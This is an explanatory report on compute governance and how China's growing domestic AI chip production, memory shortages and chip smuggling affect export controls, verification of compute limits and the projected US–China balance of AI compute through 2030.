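# How China's domestic AI chips affect international limits on computing power

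## What is compute governance, and what did it assume about who makes the chips?

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power that AI systems need. "Compute" can mean either the number of operations a machine performs each second or the total number it performs during a job. These operations are counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. AI developers use compute for training, when they adjust a model's internal numbers over a very large body of data, and for inference, when they run the finished model for its users. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but users ask for so many answers that inference accounts for most of the compute used, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) noted in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

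Nearly all of this work runs on AI chips (also called AI accelerators), which are processors for AI arithmetic, such as the GPUs of the American firm Nvidia or the Ascend line of the Chinese firm Huawei. Chip speeds vary widely, so analysts often measure a mix of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) with the same total peak arithmetic speed. They also distinguish a country's compute stock, the AI chips installed there at a given time, from its flow, the chips it adds in a year.

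Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, gave four reasons why a government that wants to influence AI might start with the chips. Large AI projects are hard to hide because they put thousands of chips in one place and use a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so their owners can keep other people from using them. Their speed, memory and connections can be measured, and very few firms can make the chips. Data, algorithms and trained models have none of these properties, because anyone who has a copy can make another. Training a leading model also already cost tens of millions of dollars when the group wrote, which limited the number of developers a regulator would have to watch.

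The same researchers listed the weak points of compute governance: training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and some narrow models may be dangerous on very little of it. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay by a critic of US policy, the idea began among AI safety researchers who worried about misuse by anyone, but around 2021 and 2022 in Washington its focus narrowed to China. The essay argues that a policy aimed at China makes it harder to agree on a common safety regime with China.

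### Four uses of control over compute

A government can deny compute by keeping chips, or the machines that make them, from reaching a target, without the target's agreement. US export controls on China are the main case. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, Barath Harithas describes their aim as raising the price of entry. He writes that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs and that a leading model in 2030 may take millions, a scale that a country would struggle to reach with a mix of smuggled, downgraded and domestically made chips.

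Reporting rules require chip owners to provide information but leave the chips where they are. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, required US developers to notify the government of current or planned training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. In February 2024, when Sastry and colleagues published their paper, no publicly known model had passed 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

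A compute threshold is the amount of compute, in a training run or a cluster, above which a rule of this kind applies. The executive order had one threshold for the total compute of a run and another, 10²⁰ FLOP per second, for the speed of a cluster. At its theoretical peak, a cluster of that speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, a little under twelve days, but real clusters run well below their peak and take longer. US export controls use another unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 either way. Any threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute.

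Verification is needed if two governments agree to a limit and each wants evidence that the other is keeping it. No two governments have yet tried this with AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, split the work into three jobs: stop monitored data centres from breaking the rule, make sure that new chips go into monitored data centres, and find hidden chips. Declarations, which are formal statements by each state of the chips or facilities it holds, would cover most existing chips, and inspectors could then check them. Upstream verification would count new chips by monitoring the plants that make the parts. Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in or next to a chip that report or limit where or how it is used, could help at the monitored sites.

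Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as a threshold falls. Satellites reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. If inspectors can account for every new chip, they need to search only once, when the agreement starts. The agreement therefore depends heavily on tracking chips at the factories.

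### How an AI chip comes to be made, and by whom

An AI chip starts as a design, and Nvidia, an American company, dominates this stage. AMD, also American, is its nearest rival among firms that sell chips, and Google designs its own accelerators. Engineers design chips with electronic design automation software, which simulates a circuit and translates it into instructions for a factory. The two leading suppliers of that software, Synopsys and Cadence, are also American.

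The factory, or fab, needs machines from a few toolmakers. Lithography machines use light to print the circuit's pattern on a silicon wafer. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced kind, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and print more coarsely. Other tools lay down thin films, etch them and inspect the result. The leading makers of these tools are the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

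The fab uses these tools to build up the circuit layer by layer, then cuts the wafer into dies. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a logic die does arithmetic. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the world's advanced logic dies.

A logic die sits idle unless data reaches it quickly, and ordinary memory is too slow for AI work. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivers data faster by stacking memory dies and placing the stack right beside the logic die. Only the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron supply it at scale. Packaging then joins one or more logic dies to their HBM in a single unit. TSMC also leads in packaging, and Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative to its CoWoS process at comparable scale or yield (the share of units that work).

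Server makers mount the finished chips on boards and assemble them into racks. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do most of this, and American companies such as Dell and Supermicro sell servers under their own names. The servers then go into data centres. Outside China, the American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the business of renting out data centres' computing power.

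A chokepoint is a stage of production with so few suppliers that they can deny others access to it. EUV lithography, advanced logic, HBM and advanced packaging are all chokepoints. Server assembly hardly qualifies, since many firms could do it. None of the leading firms at any stage is Chinese, but they fall under more than one government. Washington restricts sales by the foreign firms partly by applying its rules to goods made abroad with American technology and partly by pressing allies. The Cairo Review essay describes Japan and the Netherlands as unwilling participants who still push back on some of the terms. If these governments agreed to deny goods to outsiders unless every member consented, or agreed to deny them without consulting the outsiders, they would form what arms control specialists call a supplier cartel.

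The US has extended its controls along this chain in stages. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department prohibited sales to China of the chips most relevant to AI and restricted the advanced tools and software for making them. On 17 October 2023 it changed the performance thresholds, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. Both were versions of Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market that had met the earlier limits. On 2 December 2024 it added controls on HBM and more chipmaking tools, and put many more Chinese companies on the Entity List, a register of firms that suppliers may not serve without a licence. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips meant to stop China from getting them through third countries. The Trump administration withdrew it in May. In April 2025 the government banned exports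 of the H20, another Nvidia chip for China, but that summer it agreed to license them. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. By the end of 2025 Washington had relaxed its controls on finished chips but kept those on memory and tools.

### Denying chips and counting them

Proposals to limit AI through chips mostly took this supply chain as given, and so assumed that whoever controls the chokepoints can both deny chips and count them. As long as TSMC makes every advanced logic die, its order book is a nearly complete record of them, and a government with influence over TSMC can both see that record and block orders. Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme for new chips depends on this. Inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication to installation, the parties would by default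 refuse transfers to outsiders, and production would stop at any fab that inspectors could not track. They judge that this would work today because so few plants exist.

They judge only technical feasibility and explicitly leave sovereignty aside. That omission may matter little for a fab in Taiwan, but sovereignty is most of the problem for a fab in Shanghai, because nobody outside China can halt production there without Beijing's consent.

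The power to deny chips and the power to count them are separate. Denial depends on the buyer having no other supplier, so it weakens gradually as a country indigenizes, replacing foreign suppliers with domestic ones stage by stage. A Chinese accelerator might combine a domestic logic die with Korean memory, in which case denying memory would still work after denying logic had stopped working. Counting depends on being able to inspect the plants or their books, and it becomes less accurate as soon as one production line starts up that outsiders cannot see, even if its chips are bad.

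This means that a supplier can lose track of how many chips a country has long before it loses the ability to deny it chips. Something like this has already happened with China. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, reached the 7-nanometre generation in 2022 by exposing each layer several times with DUV machines, which Harithas says was well beyond what experts had thought possible. The controls on EUV machines and HBM still limit how many good chips China can make (the next section gives the figures), but outsiders have to estimate the number. Harithas expects Beijing to keep capacity and yields secret, and thinks Washington might learn of a major advance only one or two years late. He offers little direct evidence for this forecast, but China has a clear incentive for secrecy.

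Denying chip exports can also make chip counts less reliable more directly, by pushing trade into smuggling. Nvidia's open sales produce invoices, but smuggled chips may leave no reliable record, and CSIS's tally of Chinese chips omits them because they were too hard to quantify. Counts were also incomplete outside China. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. It could attribute another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners.

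The reverse order is also possible. If China made all its own chips, denying it foreign ones would no longer work, but it could still open its fabs and memory plants to inspectors in exchange for something it wanted. Foreign suppliers are unlikely to win back customers who have learned to do without them, whereas a government can let its chips be counted again by agreeing to it. For anyone who wants mutual limits, losing the ability to deny chips is therefore a separate problem from losing the ability to count them, and fixing the second is at least partly up to Beijing.

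Sastry and colleagues anticipated some of this. They listed decoupling, the growth of separate supply chains, among the risks of compute governance, and they reported a worry that the controls were speeding up China's development of its own chips and so reducing US control over compute. Others replied that China had started down this path long before the controls of October 2022. Both positions can be right, because a programme that predates the controls can still gain money, customers and urgency from them.

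### The position in December 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The September meeting in Washington produced no formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), but the two governments announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and Beijing called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each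 side would tell the other. In November, before the third meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still listed the channel among the things the talks were meant to establish, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

That meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the talks includes it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. The United States and China have no agreed limit on compute. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened the rules again, this time on Chinese customers who rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. The two presidents were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

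## How independent of foreign suppliers is China's AI chip production?

China designs its own AI chips and makes a growing share of their parts, but its fabs still run mostly on foreign tools, and much of the memory in its best chips comes from South Korea. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power produced by Chinese chip designers. Huawei designed its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, but a teardown found logic dies from Taiwan's TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. The 2026 Ascend 950 series probably gets far more of its logic from the Chinese chipmaker SMIC.

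### Tools

Foreign firms supply most of the machines in Chinese fabs. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee that campaigns for tighter controls, says China spent $38 billion in 2024 with companies such as ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. The broker Bernstein, cited in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, puts Chinese toolmakers' share of tool sales in China at over a quarter in 2026, up from under a tenth in 2021.

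The gap is widest in lithography. The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, and Epoch AI does not expect a Chinese equivalent until after 2030. Even Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted an industry analyst who called the most advanced lithography machines a remaining bottleneck.

Chinese fabs have bought DUV machines in bulk and by one estimate now have at least 340, more than double the number at the end of 2023. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), so a ban on new sales would take years to slow their expansion. A ban on servicing would work sooner. IO+ expects yields to degrade within 12 to 18 months if ASML stops maintaining its machines. Chinese fabs could reduce the effect, since some were already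 upgrading old ASML machines with second-hand parts and outside engineers, according to a December 2025 Financial Times report cited by the House committee.

The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would stop most remaining sales of DUV machines and the servicing of machines at advanced fabs. The Dutch government rejected it in November 2026. In early December, Congress had not decided whether to attach it to the annual defence bill.

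### Logic dies

SMIC can make advanced logic dies without EUV, but at lower density and yield. Its best process in mass production has about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Industry insiders put the yield at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. David Dai of Bernstein says China's chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have.

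Huawei seems to have given the 950 smaller dies because of the low yield. Defects fall fairly evenly across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one than a small die. The 950 has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C has two of about 665.

For a while Huawei also got dies from TSMC. Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, ordered nearly three million of them as if for its own products and diverted them to Huawei. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected this stock to run out by the middle of 2026 and SMIC to have enough capacity to replace it (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*). It estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, while its baseline forecast for Huawei's Ascend chips needed at most 20,000 a month.

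This cannot be confirmed from SMIC's own reports, because the company publishes one capacity figure for chips of all kinds. In the third quarter of 2026 it was about 1.12 million wafers a month, counted as 8-inch wafers. The 60,000 advanced wafers are 12-inch, with 2.25 times the area, so they would make up only about an eighth of the total. SMIC also has little idle capacity to switch to AI chips. Its fabs ran at 97.3% of capacity that quarter, according to *中芯Q3報喜 獲利4.2億美元年增1.2倍*, a report in the Chinese-language World Journal (世界新聞網).

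More capacity may come from other Chinese companies. Huawei is building its own fabs and has set up a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines. Reuters reported that Huali, a Shanghai foundry, was preparing a 7-nanometre line. Hua Hong, a larger Chinese foundry, completed its purchase of Huali in the third quarter of 2026 (Feng, 2026, *Hua Hong Q3 profit jumps 147pc on AI-driven demand*).

Outsiders disagree widely even about past output. The House committee wrote in April 2026 that SMIC had not yet made advanced logic chips at production volume, and it repeated an estimate by US officials that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Patel and colleagues put that year's shipments at 805,000 and called the 200,000 figure much too low. Some of the gap may be chips made with TSMC dies, which an estimate of Chinese fabs' capacity would leave out.

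### High-bandwidth memory

Memory is now the tighter constraint. CXMT is the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary computer memory used to build high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 25 November 2026) concluded that no Chinese company could produce HBM in volume.

CXMT is close to limited production of HBM3E, the generation that accounted for most HBM revenue worldwide in mid-2026. In August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making small quantities. Two months later, a Reuters story published in The Standard as *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* described it as still preparing limited production. Reuters's anonymous sources put the yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One of them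 said the chips performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, the previous generation, in tests.

Low yields are only part of the reason CXMT makes so little HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, another SemiAnalysis study, estimate that only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month went to HBM at the end of 2025, and expect about 30,000 by the end of 2026. Ordinary DRAM is more profitable during the current shortage, and a wafer produces more than three times as many bits of it. CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely on ordinary DRAM, and the prospectus for its stock market listing does not mention HBM. Beijing could push the company to give more wafers to HBM, and Wang and colleagues include such pressure in their forecast, but it would do less to improve yields. They estimate that 35% of CXMT's HBM3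 survives the making of the DRAM dies and 70% of that survives stacking, so about a quarter ends up usable.

So far, China has made up for its shortage of domestic high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a foreign stockpile. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before the US controls of December 2024 took effect. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement, according to Patel and colleagues.

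Smuggling has added to the stock since then. Wang and colleagues describe intermediaries in third countries who ship partly assembled modules that the rules do not treat as finished AI chips. Chinese buyers then remove the HBM and package it with their own processors. This memory costs several times what buyers outside China pay, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). Huawei has raised the price of its newest chip by 20% to 50% in two months. By November it was telling some clients to find their own HBM, according to a report covered in Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026).

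### Packaging and software

Packaging is the strongest stage of China's chip production. Foreign chip companies have sent assembly work to JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades, and those firms now have the scale and experience to take on harder jobs. JCET has developed packaging that puts logic and memory side by side or stacks them. Many of the machines for the newest technique, which bonds dies directly to one another, are European, but US export controls don't cover most of them. China's share of sales at the Dutch firm Besi, which leads in one type of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Larger packages will still be hard to make at good yields, and Epoch AI expects most of Huawei's planned speed gains through 2028 to depend on them.

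Chinese firms depend on foreign software for both chip design and AI development. Their engineers still design chips mostly with tools from Synopsys, Cadence and the German-owned Siemens EDA, although Beijing supports domestic alternatives such as Empyrean. Their AI developers learned to program with CUDA, Nvidia's software for its chips, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers available to help, but never completed a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

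Running finished models on Huawei's chips has gone better. *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that by December 2026 DeepSeek was serving its V4.1 Flash model to large numbers of users on Ascend and had published the code it used. Chinese media compared DeepSeek's results with Nvidia's published ones and found that the 950DT, the strongest chip in the 950 series, ran at 30% to 40% of the speed of Nvidia's B200 and slightly faster than the older H200. Because the comparison combines results from two sources, it is only a rough guide.

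### How many chips, and with whose memory

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of the compute Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship. Memory limits Huawei's production, so Epoch AI added up the number of chips that each source of memory could support. The last column below divides the 880,000 using Epoch AI's conversion rates, which put the peak arithmetic performance of a 950 at about 0.5 times that of an H100 and a 910C at about 0.8 times.

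| Memory | Chip | Units | H100-equivalents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth memory, not HBM | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The 950PR figure is a shipping target that Tom's Hardware reported earlier. Huawei says it designed the chip's HBM itself but does not name the manufacturer. Epoch AI infers that the memory is closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones, because it has only half the bandwidth of the 910C's memory and, in a purported photograph of the chip, sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. CXMT could supply LPDDR in the quantities needed.

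Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stockpiled stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 older 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight each. Those chips contain about 6.1 million stacks, but Huawei would have used about 7.6 million to make them if a fifth of the packages failed. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate. HBM smuggled in 2025 replaced some of the stockpiled stacks, which left enough for another 150,000 910Cs, or 430,000 in total.

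Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese HBM starts from the SemiAnalysis wafer figures, which it treats as rates that CXMT reaches only at the end of each year. It also allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. Together, these adjustments cut Huawei's estimated 2026 output with domestic HBM by a factor of four. The estimate assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of the HBM from XMC, a smaller firm in Wuhan, whose output it sets at a tenth of CXMT's. But XMC's HBM line has been under construction since early 2024, and Tom's Hardware found no confirmed production. Without XMC, the estimate of 240,000 chips would fall by about 12%. CXMT's own output is a bigger concern. At four stacks per chip, 240,000 chips need nearly a million good stacks, but in late October CXMT was still preparing limited production of HBM3E and had struggled to make HBM3 reliably.

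Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures "highly speculative". It based them on the revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung memory that analysts suspect of selling restricted HBM to China. It treated their revenue above a normal level as sales of smuggled HBM, converted that revenue to gigabytes at $15 each, and assumed that 80% of the memory went to Huawei. If the distributors charged more than $15 per gigabyte, as grey-market prices suggest, the same revenue would correspond to less memory.

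The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The timing of 950DT deliveries could still lower the actual number. The chip reached Huawei's cloud service in August, but the large systems built from it were still being tested in early December, and volume supply was due at the end of the year or early in 2027. Some recent buyers must wait until the second half of 2027. Half of the 320,000 950DTs in the estimate would go to DeepSeek if it carries out its reported plan to install at least 160,000 in Inner Mongolia.

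In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that in 2026 CXMT would make about 2 million stacks of HBM, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and that Huawei could not make even a million chips without more foreign HBM. Their forecast for domestic HBM has held up well, as Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips is slightly below their range. If Epoch AI is right, they were wrong about how long the foreign stockpile would last and about the 950PR. They had judged lower-bandwidth memory unsuitable for running leading models at scale, but Huawei used it in the 950PR, a chip for prefill, the stage at which a model reads the user's prompt. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory bandwidth.

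The share of output made without foreign parts therefore depends on whether the 950PR's memory is Chinese. If it is, as Epoch AI thinks likely, about a million of the 1.5 million chips could be made without foreign logic or memory. Chips with Chinese HBM, which suit a much wider range of work, account for only about 14% of the compute. All of the chips are made with some foreign tools.

The 910Cs that use the stockpile supply almost 40% of the year's compute, more than their share of units. To replace them once the stockpile runs out, Huawei would need about 670,000 more 950DTs, nearly three times as many as it can make with Chinese HBM in 2026. CXMT's planned expansion could cover much of that in 2027, but if the expansion is delayed or yields stay near 25%, Huawei's total compute could fall.

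Other Chinese designers want the same memory. Cambricon has raised the price of its next chip, and Iluvatar CoreX is doubling its shipments to ByteDance, TikTok's developer, to 100,000 chips this year. If Huawei produces about 80% of the compute, Chinese designers together would make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

### The chokepoints that still hold

As of December 2026, EUV lithography is still a complete chokepoint because China has no machines and no substitute. Foreign suppliers therefore still control logic chips more advanced than SMIC's, though they no longer control 7-nanometre chips. HBM is also still a chokepoint, but China gets some through smuggling, and CXMT is starting to reduce the dependence on foreign suppliers. China also relies on ASML to service its DUV machines, and the Dutch government has so far declined to stop this servicing completely. Packaging is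 no longer a chokepoint, and dependence on CUDA is falling faster for running models than for training them. Beijing's requests in the 2025 trade talks suggest that the limits on HBM hurt it most. Patel and colleagues report that it asked Washington to relax those limits but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC.

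## How will the balance of AI compute between the United States and China change by 2030?

The 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese designers are making in 2026 are one of several flows into China's stock of AI compute. The stock changes by a simple rule:

next year's stock = this year's stock − chips retired + domestic output + legal imports + smuggled chips

Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres abroad. These should be counted separately, because the host country can cut off access to them and an inspector in China would not find them.

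### The two stocks at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total of about 20 million. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any of the largest American owners.

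These figures include the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, but Epoch AI omits the smaller numbers designed by Meta and Microsoft. For China, it counts chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei but leaves out those from other Chinese designers and all smuggled chips. Koopmanschap and Barten list 3.36 million chips under small or unknown owners. That number also seems to be in H100-equivalents, since their totals match Epoch AI's. If a tenth of those chips were in China, the Chinese stock would be about a sixth larger.

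*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives the fullest breakdown of China's stock of AI compute. It adds up every supply channel, including chips from nine Chinese designers other than Huawei, which total about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

| Channel | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 1.1 million together with domestic output |
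| Domestic output | 904,000 | Huawei only, included above |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 660,000 |
| Total in China | 1.8 million | 1.8 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | not counted |

The totals agree partly by chance, since ChinaTalk includes chips from more Chinese designers and Epoch AI counts more smuggled chips. Using the larger figure for both domestic and smuggled chips gives the equivalent of about 2.0 million H100s. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a Chinese official's speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 × 10²¹ FLOP per second at the end of 2025. If the official meant 16-bit operations, that is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s.

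The smuggling figure is the least certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it in two ways. Indictments and press investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents left legitimate supply chains, almost half of them in a single case against employees of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI guessed that such cases reveal about a quarter of all diversion, allowed for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and got 530,000. Its second method multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by their likely sales and gave 700,000. Combining the two gave a median of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Much depends on the guessed detection rate, which Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Trade records offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024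 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

Rented compute is even harder to estimate, and ChinaTalk's range is 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use it for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. That seems too pessimistic, since most of the data traffic in a training run stays inside the data centre. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, writes that ByteDance and Alibaba already train language models on American chips in third countries.

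Location matters more than ownership in counting the American stock, because American companies also build abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own chips. Applying those shares to the 20 million H100-equivalents gives about 14 million in the United States and 2 million in China, a ratio of about seven to one. OpenAI alone had access to about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's conversion of the power capacity that the company disclosed.

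Harithas of CSIS had projected a much narrower gap for the same date, with 14.3 million accelerators for the United States and 4.6 million for China. He counted chips without adjusting for their speed, and 1.9 million of the Chinese ones were Nvidia's H20 and a sister model. An H20 has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of an H100.

### What each side will add

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and nearly 100 million in 2028. If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million in 2028, little more than it is making in 2026 with help from its stockpile of foreign HBM.

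Chinese memory output grows quickly in this projection. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia's chips also do more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory, and that advantage grows from 2.7 times to 9 times over the same period. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia about 200 times as much computing power in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028.

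If only chips made with Chinese memory are counted, Huawei gains on Nvidia. The gap widens only when the comparison starts from Huawei's total 2026 output, which is about 4% of Nvidia's and depends heavily on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and on the slower memory in the 950PR. A forecast that the gap will grow therefore depends mostly on Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM running out without a replacement. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers could provide, it would make about 11 million H100-equivalents. However, the memory would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

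Epoch AI offers only a rough, deliberately optimistic calculation of Chinese production in 2030. It assumes that Chinese firms start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at most 18% of Nvidia's projected output in 2028. Some analysts expect only 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month, which would lower the range by 30%. The calculation also relies on assumptions about the speed and memory of a chip that Huawei has not yet described.

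Nvidia's figures alone understate the American side. By Epoch AI's count, its chips make up a little over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of Google's processors doubled from the previous quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than twice the computing power of the chips Huawei will make all year.

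### Running the rule to 2030

The table below starts from 14.4 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 2.0 million in China. No source gives a measured retirement rate, so the table assumes that a tenth of each country's stock is retired every year.

The estimate of American additions follows Epoch AI's projection for Nvidia, with Nvidia's 2027 output set at 48 million by assuming steady growth from 2026 to 2028. If Nvidia keeps 60% of the market and the United States keeps receiving 72% of the chips, the country adds about 1.2 times Nvidia's output each year, or 28 million in 2026 and 120 million in 2028. Epoch AI's projection ends in 2028, so additions are assumed to stay at 120 million a year in 2029 and 2030.

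Both Chinese cases start with domestic output of 1.1 million in 2026. In the low case, Huawei has only Chinese HBM from 2027 on. Total output from Chinese designers falls to 0.5 million in 2027 as the stockpile runs out, then rises to 1.5 million a year from 2028. Smugglers bring in 0.2 million a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range for 2025, and there are no legal imports. Washington has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, but Bresnick reported in June 2026 that Beijing had not approved the purchases.

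In the high case, Huawei's output reaches 15 million in 2030, the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range, and other designers bring the total to 22 million. Total output slightly more than doubles every year, and that growth would take more memory in 2028 than Epoch AI expects Chinese firms to supply. Smuggling adds 1.3 million a year, the high end of estimates for 2025. Chinese companies also buy a million H200s a year from 2027, fewer than the 1.5 million H20s they bought before the April 2025 ban.

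| End of year | United States (millions of H100e) | China, low case | China, high case | Ratio, low case | Ratio, high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 14 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7 | 7 |
| 2026 | 41 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 13 | 10 |
| 2027 | 94 | 3.5 | 8.4 | 27 | 11 |
| 2028 | 205 | 4.8 | 15 | 42 | 14 |
| 2029 | 304 | 6.1 | 26 | 50 | 12 |
| 2030 | 394 | 7.2 | 48 | 55 | 8 |

In the low case, the American lead grows every year and reaches 55 to 1, while China's stock of AI compute more than triples. In the high case, the lead doubles by 2028 and then shrinks almost to where it started, while China's stock grows 24-fold. The lead shrinks partly because the projection assumes that American additions stay flat after 2028.

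The American figures in the table are less certain than the Chinese ones because they assume that Nvidia's output roughly doubles every year. If the United States added half as much each year, the ratio of American to Chinese compute in the high case would stay near 7 through 2028 and fall to about 4 by 2030. Errors in the starting stock matter much less because later additions are far larger. If smugglers had brought in 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, the top of Epoch AI's range, China's 2030 stock would be only about 0.6 million larger.

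### Enough compute for what?

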